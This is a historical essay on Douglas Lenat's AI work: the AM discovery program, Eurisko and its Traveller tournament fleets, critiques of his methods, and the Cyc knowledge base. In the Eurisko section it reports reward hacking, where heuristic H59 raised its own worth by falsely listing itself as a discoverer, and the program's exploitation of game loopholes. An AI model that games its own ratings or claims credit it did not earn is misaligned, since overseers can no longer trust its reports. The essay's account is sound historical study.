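# Douglas Lenat: His Career and Ideas, from the AM Program to Cycorp

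## Lenat's training and the AM program: mathematical discovery by rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) was an American computer scientist who worked on artificial intelligence for half a century. He earned his doctorate at Stanford University in 1976 with AM, a program that proposed mathematical concepts and conjectures. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 1976 and at Stanford from 1978, and in those years he built Eurisko, a successor to AM that could change its own rules. In 1984 he moved to MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, to start Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge by hand in a form a computer can reason with. At the end of 1994 he moved Cyc from MCC into a separate company, Cycorp, which he ran until his death on August 31, 2023. Late in life he argued that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT,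 need a store of knowledge like Cyc's if people are to trust them.

Lenat paid his way through the University of Pennsylvania by programming, and left in 1972 with bachelor's degrees in mathematics and physics and a master's degree in applied mathematics. At Stanford he first worked on getting computers to write programs from examples of inputs and outputs. He prepared *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search* (1976) for his oral examination on May 19, 1976, and his thesis, *AM* (1976), appeared as a Stanford report that July. In the thesis he thanked his supervisor, Cordell Green, and the other members of his committee, Bruce Buchanan, Edward Feigenbaum, Donald Knuth and Allen Newell. Newell had co-written one of the earliest theorem-proving programs in the 1950s, and Buchanan and Feigenbaum had worked on Dendral, which used chemists' rules to identify molecules. Lenat was therefore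 working among people who already thought of intelligence as search guided by knowledge.

Their approach is now called symbolic AI. It uses explicit statements and rules that people can read, rather than patterns learned by a neural network. Many of the rules are heuristics, or rules of thumb that suggest a promising step without guaranteeing that it succeeds, like looking for lost keys in yesterday's coat. Lenat programmed in Lisp, a language in which a program is data that another program can inspect and change. Each of AM's mathematical concepts had a definition written as a small Lisp program, so AM could make a new concept by altering or combining old definitions.

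Most earlier programs that did mathematics were provers. A person supplied a statement, and the program searched for a chain of logical steps that led to it. Woodrow Bledsoe, who worked on such provers, complained in 1971 that choosing which known theorems the machine should work from, which was left to the human user, usually took more skill than everything the machine did. Lenat quotes this complaint in *Evaluating AM* (1979), a later version of the thesis's chapter on AM's performance. He wanted to automate this kind of judgment. AM received no statement to prove and had no concept of proof. It was meant to come up with concepts worth defining, and with relationships between them that seemed to hold in every example it tried.

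### Concepts, heuristics and the agenda

Lenat started AM with 115 concepts, nearly all about sets, lists and operations on them, such as union, deletion and composition. He aimed to give it roughly the concepts a four-year-old has, and left out numbers, proof and infinity. Each concept was a record with about 25 named slots, or facets, including Definitions, Examples, Generalizations, Conjectures and Worth (a number from 0 to 1000). Most facets began blank. AM worked only by filling in facets or checking their contents, but filling one in could create new concepts, each with blank facets of its own.

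With two hundred concepts and up to twenty blanks in each, about 4,000 tasks are open at any moment. A typical run got through about 200 tasks in total, so nearly everything depended on the order. AM kept an agenda, a ranked list of tasks with the reasons for doing each, and it always took the task at the top. The rank came from this formula:

priority = min(1, √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

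The Rs are the ratings of the reasons for the task, and A, F and C are the worths of the action, the facet and the concept involved. Lenat's example is the task "check the examples of primes", backed by four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the summed squares is about 648, which is scaled to 0.648. Checking has a worth of 100, the Examples facet 700 and primes 800, so the second bracket comes to 630 and the priority to 408. Each task was also allowed a tenth of its priority in seconds of computing time and half of it in units of memory. Lenat called the formula an ad hoc guess that he had expected to revise but never did, because it worked.

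The reasons came from about 250 heuristics. Each had an if-part, which tested the situation, and a then-part, which could put a task on the agenda, create a concept or add an entry to a facet. Lenat attached each heuristic to the concept it was about, often a very general one. A rule about operations also applied to union and multiplication, which are kinds of operation. When AM took up a task, it collected the relevant rules by starting at the task's concept and moving up through its generalizations.

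### From equal sets to numbers

AM started with no concept of number, and it arrived at one because two sets or lists picked at random are rarely equal. If a test succeeded on some examples but fewer than 5% of those tried, one heuristic added the task of generalizing that test to AM's agenda, because a slightly looser version might be more interesting. In Lenat's example, AM compared 244 random pairs of lists and found two equal pairs. The heuristic then gave its reason for generalizing the equality test a rating of 363, three times the ratio of failures to successes.

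The task produced a test for "same size", another for "same first element", and some useless ones. The two good tests come from the usual definition of equality for lists, which says that two lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the remainders are equal too, and so on to the end. Without the condition on first elements, the definition requires only that both lists end at the same point, meaning that they have the same length. For example, the lists (a b c) and (x y z) are not equal, but they pass this new test.

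AM next applied an operation called Canonize to the pair "equal" and "same size". Canonize looks for a function f such that x and y are the same size exactly when f(x) and f(y) are equal. One such function replaces every element with the same token, so (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T). These collections of T's behave like the natural numbers, written as tally marks, and the user renamed them "Numbers". Joining (T T) to (T T T) gives five T's, so the union operation, restricted to such collections, is addition. AM reached multiplication by four routes, including repeated addition and pairing elements from two sets. When the results agreed, the heuristics raised multiplication's worth.

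### From multiplication to primes

Multiplication's high worth led AM to more tasks, including inverting multiplication. The inverse takes a number and returns every group of numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number. For 12, the groups are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). AM used this inverse to compose the operation "divisors of", and filled in examples.

| Number | Its divisors | How many |
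|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 1, 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 1, 3, 9 | 3 |
| 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 6 |
| 49 | 1, 7, 49 | 3 |

Here AM applied a heuristic about extremes: if an operation turns some inputs into extreme outputs, make a concept of those inputs. The outputs of "divisors of" are sets, and very small sets are extreme, so AM defined concepts for numbers with no divisors, one divisor, two divisors and three divisors. It found no numbers without divisors, and only the number 1 had exactly one. It found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors, a group that includes 7 but not 6, and they showed no visible pattern.

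Numbers with three divisors led AM to rate the primes as important. All 11 examples were perfect squares, so AM took their square roots and found that each root had exactly two divisors. The root of 49 is 7, for example, and the root of 169 is 13. AM computed the chance of coincidence as below one in a thousand and raised the rating of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then named them "Primes".

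AM then went back to the groups of numbers that multiply to a given number. It found 13 patterns in the case of 12 and tested them on the other known cases, where two held up. One was that every number has a group containing only primes. AM defined a relation that picks out these groups and ran a routine check on whether it ever returns more than one. It never did, apart from problems at 0 and 1. The resulting conjecture, which AM supported with 17 examples, is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which states that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one group of primes.

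The same steps, with addition in place of multiplication, led AM to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM labelled it "cute but useless" because, when primes first appeared, a heuristic had recorded that the useful conjectures about them would involve multiplication or division. Lenat thought the label was correct. He also answered the suspicion that he had tuned AM to produce one famous result by pointing out that the same set of rules had led to both conjectures. In *Evaluating AM*, he wrote that a rule useful for only one discovery merely encodes that discovery, and that he would rather lose the discovery than include such a rule.

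### What AM reached, and who helped

By Lenat's count in *Evaluating AM*, AM defined about 200 new concepts. He judged some 130 acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen of those significant. He called the other sixty or seventy "real losers", such as the set of even primes, whose only member is 2. In the abstract of his 1977 conference paper, *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, he wrote that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, which is more than this count supports. AM also overlooked things that a student would not. It defined exponentiation but dropped it after finding no properties of it, and it never came close to discovering fractions. At times it repeatedly composed the operation Compose with itself.

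AM proved nothing, and Lenat's statements conflict on whether it found anything new. He wrote in the opening chapter of his thesis that AM discovered no new mathematics "purely on its own", though it inspired a little. *Evaluating AM* credits it with a couple of ideas new to mankind. One candidate was numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat had thought these a waste of time until AM kept returning to them. He then developed a small theory of them by hand, but later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915. The other candidate was a use for Goldbach's conjecture in geometry: any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes are prime numbers of degrees (counting 0 and 1 as prime). The geometry result is a curiosity, and the more modest statement in the thesis is the better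 assessment.

Lenat wrote that AM's best run had no help from the user, and that the best possible guidance from a user could make AM two or three times faster. But his task-by-task record of that run shows that the user gave AM good procedures for computing square roots, inverting multiplication and finding divisors. The last two were steps toward the primes. The user also supplied most of the names. A name like "Primes" adds nothing to a definition, but it helps readers recognize which of 200 definitions are impressive. Critics questioned Lenat on such points in 1984. The fairest reading of the record is that AM chose its own tasks throughout, with a person's help at several steps.

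### Lenat's experiments on AM

Because AM was a program and not just a theory of discovery, Lenat could change parts of it and see what happened. He first tested the numerical worths assigned to concepts, since many AI programs of the time worked only after careful tuning. The starting concepts had worths between 100 and 600, and he reset them all to 200. AM made the same major discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long, with the delay shrinking as the run went on. When he froze every worth at 200, including those of new concepts, AM was about five times slower and the delay grew.

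The precise weights of tasks on AM's agenda also hardly mattered, though the reasons for the tasks did. Picking at random among the top 20 tasks slowed AM by only a factor of three, though people watching found its jumps from topic to topic exasperating. Picking at random from the whole agenda, with no minimum priority and all worths set equal, slowed it at least a hundredfold. Ranking tasks by their number of reasons, regardless of how good the reasons were, also did harm, because AM never got round to whole classes of useful tasks that had only one or two reasons.

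Without the concept of equality, however, AM never rediscovered it, never reached numbers, and spent its time on dull facts about kinds of lists. Adding one concept, the Cartesian product (all pairs that take one element from each of two sets), led AM to multiplication sooner. Lenat himself concluded that AM might be more specialized than he had expected, able to advance along only one or two main lines. This is the most damaging of the results because it suggests that much of AM's progress from sets to primes depended on the choice of the 115 concepts.

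In a test in plane geometry, however, AM's general heuristics did carry over to a second subject, though an equally elementary one. Lenat spent about twenty hours adding some twenty concepts, such as point, line, angle and triangle, but no new heuristics. AM defined congruent triangles, similar triangles and parallel lines. It also repeatedly arrived at a relation that has no common name, between two triangles that share an angle and have parallel sides opposite it. It proposed no geometric conjectures of much interest.

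Lenat never tested AM by removing its heuristics one at a time. He expected to learn little from doing so, and each run took an hour or two of computing. He also noted in *Evaluating AM* that the code often combined several heuristics, which made it hard to trace what each contributed. AM's successes are therefore evidence for its concepts, rules and code as a whole, and only weak evidence for the heuristics he credited.

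Lenat was clearer about why AM stopped. Its runs ended when memory ran out, but the quality of its work had already begun to fall. AM could create new concepts but could hardly create new heuristics, so as it moved further from sets, it had to rely more on rules that were too general, such as using rules about any object to work on numbers. Lenat wrote that heuristics are rarely more than "compiled hindsight", and AM had no past results to draw on for concepts it had just created. He built Eurisko to try to solve this problem.

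### The award and the lecture of 1977

In 1977, Lenat won the Computers and Thought Award for AM. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives the award to outstanding young scientists in the field. Some accounts date his award to 1976, the year of the thesis, but IJCAI lists it under 1977, and a letter Lenat wrote about it is dated August 27, 1977. Royalties from *Computers and Thought*, a collection edited by Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, originally paid for the prize.

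In his prize lecture, *The Ubiquity of Discovery* (1977), Lenat, by then at Carnegie Mellon, treated a human being as a processor of symbols and intelligence as very efficient search through an immense space, kept within bounds by a large stock of informal rules. He held that the same kind of rules guide everyday problem solving, science and art. His main example was AM, but his own experiments with it gave only slender support for so broad a claim. He said such research should aim to demystify how people create science and art, and to build programs that extend what people can do.

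### Which mathematics is interesting?

AM's central problem was deciding which of the endless true statements of mathematics deserve attention. Lenat supplied these judgments himself by writing every small formula that turned a heuristic's finding into a rating, and AM could not make new ones. Researchers have returned to the problem in 2025 and 2026, now that AI systems produce conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them.

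*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) sets out to discover the rating formula itself, which AM could not do. It uses FunSearch, a method in which a language model writes many candidate programs and an automatic test keeps the better ones. Each program takes a mathematical item and a graph of everything known so far, and scores how interesting the item is. The search produced working formulas that a person can read, like Lenat's, but that nobody had to devise by hand. The best one from a run named for zero, successor (the next number) and equality begins by looking up the item's properties and counting the concepts already in the graph.

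Another approach is to ask what people and language models mean by "interesting". *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares the two on mathematical problems, and has the models rate the importance of eleven possible reasons for finding a problem interesting. Some would have been familiar to Lenat, since AM rated a concept more highly if it led to a surprising result, as when the four kinds of multiplication agreed, or if its definition was simple. But AM had no proofs, so it could not have applied the five reasons that concern the proof or solution: whether it is elegant, whether its ideas are new or useful elsewhere, whether there are several very different ways to reach it, and whether it avoids advanced techniques.

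*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) defines a result in pure mathematics as interesting if it belongs to the smallest framework of ideas from which one could rebuild existing mathematics. The study examines whether a model can learn to recognise such results before anyone has used them, which is the foresight that Lenat found missing in AM. It also measures how much of interestingness evaluators agree on and how much is individual taste. Lenat, who wrote AM, was the only judge of its output, which he scored as two dozen significant concepts and sixty or seventy losers.

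## Eurisko, and the dispute over what the two programs showed

Lenat joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon in 1976 and returned to Stanford in 1978 as an assistant professor. He worked on Eurisko (Greek for "I discover") at both universities. In 1978 Lenat, Woodrow Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, began condensing AM's 243 heuristics into fifty that covered most of the same ground. At Stanford, Lenat, Russell Greiner and Greg Harris built RLL, the language in which he wrote Eurisko. Lenat later said that nothing good came of the project in its first five years.

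Lenat built Eurisko in response to AM's decline. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on interviews with Lenat, reports that after AM's first 200 or so discoveries, the share of good concepts among its new ones fell from 62.5% to under 10%. AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat blamed its fixed stock of heuristics, and when he added some new ones by hand, the share of good concepts rose slightly. He then decided to have the program explore heuristics as well, just as it explored sets and numbers.

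### Heuristics that change heuristics

In Eurisko, every heuristic was a concept with its own record, made up of slots like AM's facets. AM's heuristics had one if-part and one then-part, but Eurisko's had many smaller parts, including a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant, a slower test of whether it was, and separate slots for defining new concepts and for making conjectures. Other slots held the rule's creator, running time, record of failures and worth. Because heuristics were concepts, a rule about concepts in general could apply to a heuristic and copy it, change it or lower its worth.

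*EURISKO* (1983), Lenat's main paper on the program, describes what happened to one heuristic, H12. H12's quick test was a set of conditions joined by AND, so all of them had to hold. Another heuristic was to generalize any operator with a long record of success, and H12 had such a record. A third heuristic detected the AND and made a copy of H12 with OR in its place, so any one condition was enough. The copy passed the quick test much more often than H12 did, but it passed the slower test no more often, so the extra runs of the slower test achieved nothing.

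Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the if-part of a heuristic. Another was never to generalize a quick test. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of the one about quick tests.

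Eurisko's heuristics could change anything in the program, so they could also distort the ratings of their own worth. A new heuristic, H59, soon reached a worth of 999 out of 1000, and Lenat could not see why until he watched it run. Whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Researchers now call this kind of behavior reward hacking. The heuristics could rewrite any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat added a small section of code that they could not modify. Eurisko also produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, but happened to delete that one early on, since it was machine-made too.

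Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would improve its own control code, the part that decides what to work on next, but its changes there always caused bugs. The useful changes it made to itself were to individual rules and slots.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction game from Game Designers' Workshop. In the tournament version, *Trillion Credit Squadron*, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of warships and then fights other fleets. The rules run to more than a hundred pages. Battles need little tactical skill, so the designs mostly decide who wins. A ship has about 50 parameters, such as armor, fuel and engine size. With ten values for each, a single ship has 10⁵⁰ possible designs, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships.

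Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He typed in 146 concepts, from "weapon" and "damage" to particular kinds of gun, and gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer analysis that a fleet of about twenty very large ships was best, and most entrants brought similar fleets.

Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned them into candidate rules, checked these against earlier battles, and ran new battles between fleets that followed one rule and broke another. The changes to the fleet were random at first, but the rules that passed these tests increasingly guided them. The work took about 10,000 simulated battles, according to Johnson, and 1,300 hours of computing, according to Lenat.

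For example, the energy gun, one of the available weapons, began with a worth of 500. Its worth fell to 100 over many battles, because a ship could carry enough armor to be immune to energy guns, and fleets that relied on them lost. A separate slot rated how useful the concept had been to Eurisko's own research. That rating fell only from 500 to 400, after comparisons with other weapons produced nothing useful.

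The resulting fleet had 96 ships, including 75 of a class that Lenat named after the program. They were slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. *Note to Self* (2025), a war-gamer's blog post that reprints the full list, points out that their hulls were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap. Eurisko had also found a general rule that the best choice in this game is usually close to an extreme but not at it. For example, the fleet had 96 ships when 100 were allowed, and its main class had slightly more than the minimum agility.

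Lenat gives the course of a typical battle against twenty large ships:

| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships left | Eurisko's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

Eurisko finished off its opponent in the fifth exchange. At first, Eurisko had lost more ships than its opponent but a smaller share of its fleet, 15 of 96 (16%) compared with 5 of 20 (25%). The opponent also lost one of its few big guns with each large ship that sank. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a forum discussion among Traveller players, a player named Pete attributes this to Lanchester's law, a model of combat in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers.

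Eurisko also found loopholes. In one simulated battle, a small, fast, unarmed "lifeboat" survived round after round because nothing could hit it. A player who was losing could leave such a ship in front, withdraw the rest for repairs and start the battle again. Eurisko put lifeboats in the fleet, along with ships used only to destroy an opponent's lifeboats.

Lenat took this fleet to San Mateo, California, on the July 4 weekend of 1981 and won all six rounds. Most opponents resigned within minutes, one of them before anyone fired. His opponent in the final also had a fleet with heavy armor and few large weapons, but it had no lifeboats and no weapon that could hit one. Lenat explained the repair trick to him, and he gave up.

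The organizers then banned repairs during battle, among other changes. Lenat told Johnson that they released the final 1982 rules only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko's general rules about the game still held. It applied the nearly-extreme rule in the opposite direction and designed a fleet of mostly fast ships with no armor, and this fleet won again. According to Lenat, the organizers said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

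### How much of the win was Eurisko's?

Lenat read the results each morning after an overnight run. He deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He split the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone. He credited the program with all the innovative designs, and himself with recognizing the value of some of them and catching errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

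The win is good evidence that Lenat and Eurisko together could find a design that the game's publishers had missed, but much weaker evidence that heuristics can improve heuristics. The runner-up in 1981 had designed a similar but less extreme fleet without Eurisko, so a person could come up with the main idea unaided. Lenat also never ran a simpler program on the same problem. *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, an online essay, suggests that the game may be easy to beat for anyone who simulates enough battles, and proposes trying ordinary machine learning and genetic programming on it. If these methods found an equally good fleet, there would be little reason to credit Eurisko's more unusual features.

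Parts of the story are also hard to check. Lenat wrote that the 1981 victory made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States, but *Note to Self* lists three national contests that year, with three different winners and no play-off. The design of the 1982 fleet is missing. This matters because the second win would be the better evidence of learning, since Eurisko had to carry its rules over to a changed game. In one account, the fleet's damaged ships destroyed themselves so as not to slow the others down, but the players in Pete's discussion know of no rule that allowed this, and suspect that a referee allowed it on the day.

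Eurisko had mixed results elsewhere. In chip design, where Lenat worked with James Gibbons of Stanford, it found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once and could serve as a building block for chips with several layers. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. In mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 interesting ones, 11 of which were valuable heuristics. None was the kind of powerful new rule about sets or numbers that AM had lacked.

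### Ritchie and Hanna's criticism

In August 1984 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, a critique by Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna. They objected to research that consists of impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear, because nobody else can build on it. They had tried to work out from Lenat's thesis how AM operated. They found the thesis inconsistent about the control structure and vague about some of the most important rules, and Lenat had not published the code that would have settled their questions.

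Some of the rules in the thesis begin with a condition such as "after trying to" do something. Such a condition makes no sense if AM merely collects the relevant rules and runs them once, because a rule would need a record of what the others had already tried. In a reply drafted in October 1982, Lenat explained that AM ran its rules in order and then ran them all again, while keeping a detailed trace. He admitted to "some sloppiness" in the thesis and said his critics had guessed the right answer in each of several such cases.

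Lenat made more serious admissions elsewhere in the draft. The 243 heuristics in the thesis corresponded to about 150 in the code, because he had often written several as one block. He insisted that he had described the control structure correctly but agreed that he had described the rules in too little detail. He also wrote that the obscure passages his critics had picked out were central to how AM worked, because they concerned the writing and testing of tiny Lisp programs. He said he strongly agreed with the critics' general moral and only wished they had chosen another program. His draft answers most of their detailed questions, but those answers also confirm that a reader of the thesis could not have known what produced AM's results.

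In the early 1980s, Lenat told Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who later created Mathematica, that AM had discovered nontrivial theorems. Wolfram asked which theorems, what Lenat had put in and what had come out, and "came away unconvinced", as he recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*. He feared AM would resemble a translation system he had seen at a leading university, which turned out to translate only one particular story. AM was more general than that, though it had proved no theorems. Wolfram has since become less skeptical, and wonders whether AM's heuristics might help with the question of which theorems people find interesting.

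Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, considered AM a success because its behavior was new and interesting. But he also called it a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies to explain what it got right and wrong. That criticism is a little harsh, since Lenat did run some experiments on AM, but outsiders could not easily run their own.

### The recovered source code

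In his thesis, Lenat told readers where to find AM on a Stanford computer and invited them to "steal" it, but this helped only people with access to that machine. He guarded Eurisko's code more closely. In later decades he said he had kept no copy of either program.

In November 2023, about three months after Lenat's death, a programmer who goes by White_Flame searched for the file names given in the thesis and found them in SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame describes the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The archive had kept Lenat's files, which included AM, Eurisko and material on Traveller, behind a password until he died. Another programmer, seveno4, then got Eurisko running with almost no changes in Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat had used. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it.

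Eurisko was a real, working program, and critics can now read the rules that Ritchie and Hanna had to guess at. Running it does not reproduce its discoveries, however, because the Traveller result depended partly on choices Lenat made each morning, which the code alone cannot repeat. One of AM's files is much newer than the rest, as white-flame notes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, so the files together may not be the program in the thesis. The archive still has older versions of that file. The most useful thing to do with the code is to run the experiment Lenat skipped, removing heuristics one at a time to see which discoveries disappear.

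### Why AM worked and its heuristics did not improve

Lenat answered his critics in a paper with John Seely Brown of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, published in the same issue as the critique. Its title, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, is itself a concession. Lenat and Brown said that getting a program to discover heuristics had been much harder than they expected, and that the difficulty had shown them why AM succeeded in the first place. Lenat had set out the main argument the year before, in his paper on Eurisko.

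AM changed small pieces of Lisp code, and small changes to the Lisp definition of a mathematical concept often give another sensible concept. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives the definition of a list of lists. AM had reached numbers in much the same way, by dropping one condition from the code for equality. It could do this without understanding what the new code meant, because Lisp grew out of mathematical logic and can express many basic mathematical ideas in a line or two. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked."

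As AM's concepts became more complicated, their definitions grew to half a page, and changes to them were less likely to make sense. When Lenat first let heuristics modify one another, many had an if-part or then-part more than a page long, and nearly every change produced a useless rule. So he and his colleagues divided these parts among more and more specialized slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics.

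This explanation is persuasive, and it takes away much of the credit Lenat first gave to AM's heuristics. It also means that Eurisko's success depended on people who had worked out how to describe heuristics in small, meaningful parts. Lenat admitted that the argument was circular, since he was using his conclusions to explain the same successes and failures he had drawn them from. Ken Haase, who rebuilt Lenat's work at MIT in a program called Cyrano, came to a similar view. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argued that discovery requires a close match between the form of a program's expressions and their meaning. He also credited Lenat with trying to explain AM's problems, when most AI projects were dropped after a few impressive examples.

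Lenat and Brown also asked "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries. A person recognized AM's strings of tokens as numbers, so AM was impressive partly because of the mathematics that people already knew.

### From discovery to knowledge

Lenat drew a broader lesson from Eurisko, summed up in Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), that computers can't learn a lot unless they already know a lot. For every new subject, people had to type in the concepts and find a good way to represent them, and Eurisko's discoveries never went far beyond what they had supplied. A program that learns mostly by modifying what it already knows, or by analogy with it, has little to work with if it knows little. Lenat concluded that people would first have to write down a vast amount of ordinary knowledge.

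Some of Eurisko's failures support Lenat. It broke its own control code, and he thought this happened because it had too little knowledge of programming and learning. It was also meant to build models of its users but learned very little about them, which he blamed on its lack of knowledge about people.

The tournaments, by contrast, suggest that Eurisko did not need a large store of everyday facts. It managed with 146 concepts about the game, and Lenat thought that its lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looks like. It could also use a simulator to find out within half an hour whether an idea worked. Lenat's advice in 1983 did not depend on such a store either. He recommended choosing subjects that people had barely explored, where experiments were easy to simulate, and he ranked a suitable representation above the discovery of new heuristics.

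Lenat's diagnosis therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a program needs relevant knowledge in a form it can usefully change. He never tested the broader one by giving Eurisko much more knowledge and measuring whether it learned faster. The closest he came was adding new heuristics to AM, which had helped only slightly. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, rejected the premise altogether and told Stanford Magazine that researchers should work on making machines better at reasoning and manipulating facts. The case for Lenat's view is stronger for subjects like everyday conversation, where no simulator can test which ideas are right. Lenat took up that problem in 1984, when he left Stanford to start Cyc.

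## Cyc at MCC and Cycorp: common sense written by hand

Writing down ordinary knowledge was too big a job for one professor and a few graduate students. Lenat found the money at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas. American technology companies, including Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, had set up MCC as a joint research company in 1982 because they were alarmed by the Fifth Generation project, the Japanese government's effort to build computers that could reason. MCC could fund projects that would take a decade to produce results. Lenat left Stanford for MCC in 1984 and started Cyc (short for "encyclopedia") with Mary Shepherd, another AI researcher. He later wrote that they knew they had little chance of success but saw no alternative. At the end of 1994, he moved the project from MCC to a new company, Cycorp, and became its chief executive.

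MCC's member companies paid for Cyc's first ten years. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long and critical history of the project, describes its later funding. Cycorp won its first large government contract in 1996. From then until 2005, about half its income came from US government agencies and the rest from companies, mostly for software that searches several databases with one query. Lenat admitted that only about half of this funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. Liu concludes that all of Cycorp's income since 2016 has come from commercial work. The company now sells software for hospital operations and supply chains. In July 2026 its leadership page had a memorial to Lenat but listed no successor.

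### Finding what people leave unsaid

Common-sense knowledge is what people take for granted and rarely write down. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and they cannot remember events that have not happened yet. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat liked to tell how a 1980s medical program, which lacked such knowledge, diagnosed his rusty Chevrolet with measles.

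The first plan, from 1985, was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. Lenat's team soon realized they needed the knowledge an encyclopedia leaves out because its authors assume readers have it. One of his early test passages was "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To understand it, a reader has to know something about death and war, and why a general might mourn an enemy.

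Lenat's staff, whom he called ontological engineers, looked through ordinary texts for places where the writer had relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, gives this example: "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know at once that "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", they know that "its" refers to the barn. They must therefore know that horses have heads, barns have roofs, and barns do not have heads.

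The engineer then made each of these facts as general as possible. "Horses have heads" became "animals have heads", and the engineer added that anything with a head normally has only one. A software tool helped by moving up Cyc's hierarchy of categories. An engineer could start with the fact that different horses do not share a leg and reach the rule that different physical objects do not share physical parts. A still broader rule, that different objects share nothing, would be wrong because two objects can share an owner or a price.

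Generalizing saved the engineers a great deal of work. The 10,000 most common kinds of living things form about a hundred million pairs, such as mouse and moose, and each pair might need a rule that nothing belongs to both. The engineers instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and a single rule: assume that two groups do not overlap unless one is part of the other.

Another tool warned engineers when a new statement contradicted an old one, but missing knowledge was harder to notice. Liu recounts that Cyc once concluded a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its rules implied that bronze remains bronze when it melts, and nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

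### CycL, defaults and microtheories

Cyc's knowledge base, its collection of formal statements, at first consisted of records with slots, like Eurisko's. Slots work well for a fact like the capital of a country, but they are awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" or for what one government believes another wants. By the late 1980s, the team had moved to CycL, a logical language that can express such things. CycL can also separate meanings that look alike in English. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar but different logic:

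- There is an x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king.
- For every Swede y, there is an x such that x is y's mother.

Almost every statement in Cyc is only true by default, so engineers can add exceptions, and exceptions to those. For example, teachers spend most of the day sitting down, but gym teachers do not, unless they are recovering from an injury. Lenat originally gave every statement a number for how certain it was. This became unmanageable, because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and a difference in the fifth decimal place could decide which rule won. He replaced the numbers with explicit statements that one assertion is less likely than another. Cyc's inference engine, the software that draws conclusions, collects the arguments for and against each answer, then applies further rules to choose between them. One of these rules is to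 prefer the more specific argument, so a rule about gym teachers overrides a rule about teachers.

Statements can also contradict each other because they apply to different settings. CycL handles this with microtheories, contexts within which a set of statements holds. "Vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" are in separate microtheories. Microtheories also make statements shorter, because those in the microtheory for 2023 don't have to repeat the year. One microtheory can inherit from another, so the one for Canadian professional hockey includes what holds for hockey in general. By 2023, Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories. Choosing the right one added to the work of entering knowledge and could take even a trained specialist several minutes, according to a 2010 paper by Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran that Liu quotes.

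### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc reasons with the case of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. The question is whether that person is smiling. Six everyday rules are enough to answer it:

1. People love their children.
2. Learning that someone you love has achieved something important makes you happy.
3. People smile when something makes them happy.
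4. For a person, taking a first step is an important achievement.
5. Someone who sees an event knows who did it and what they did.
6. A daughter is one of a person's children.

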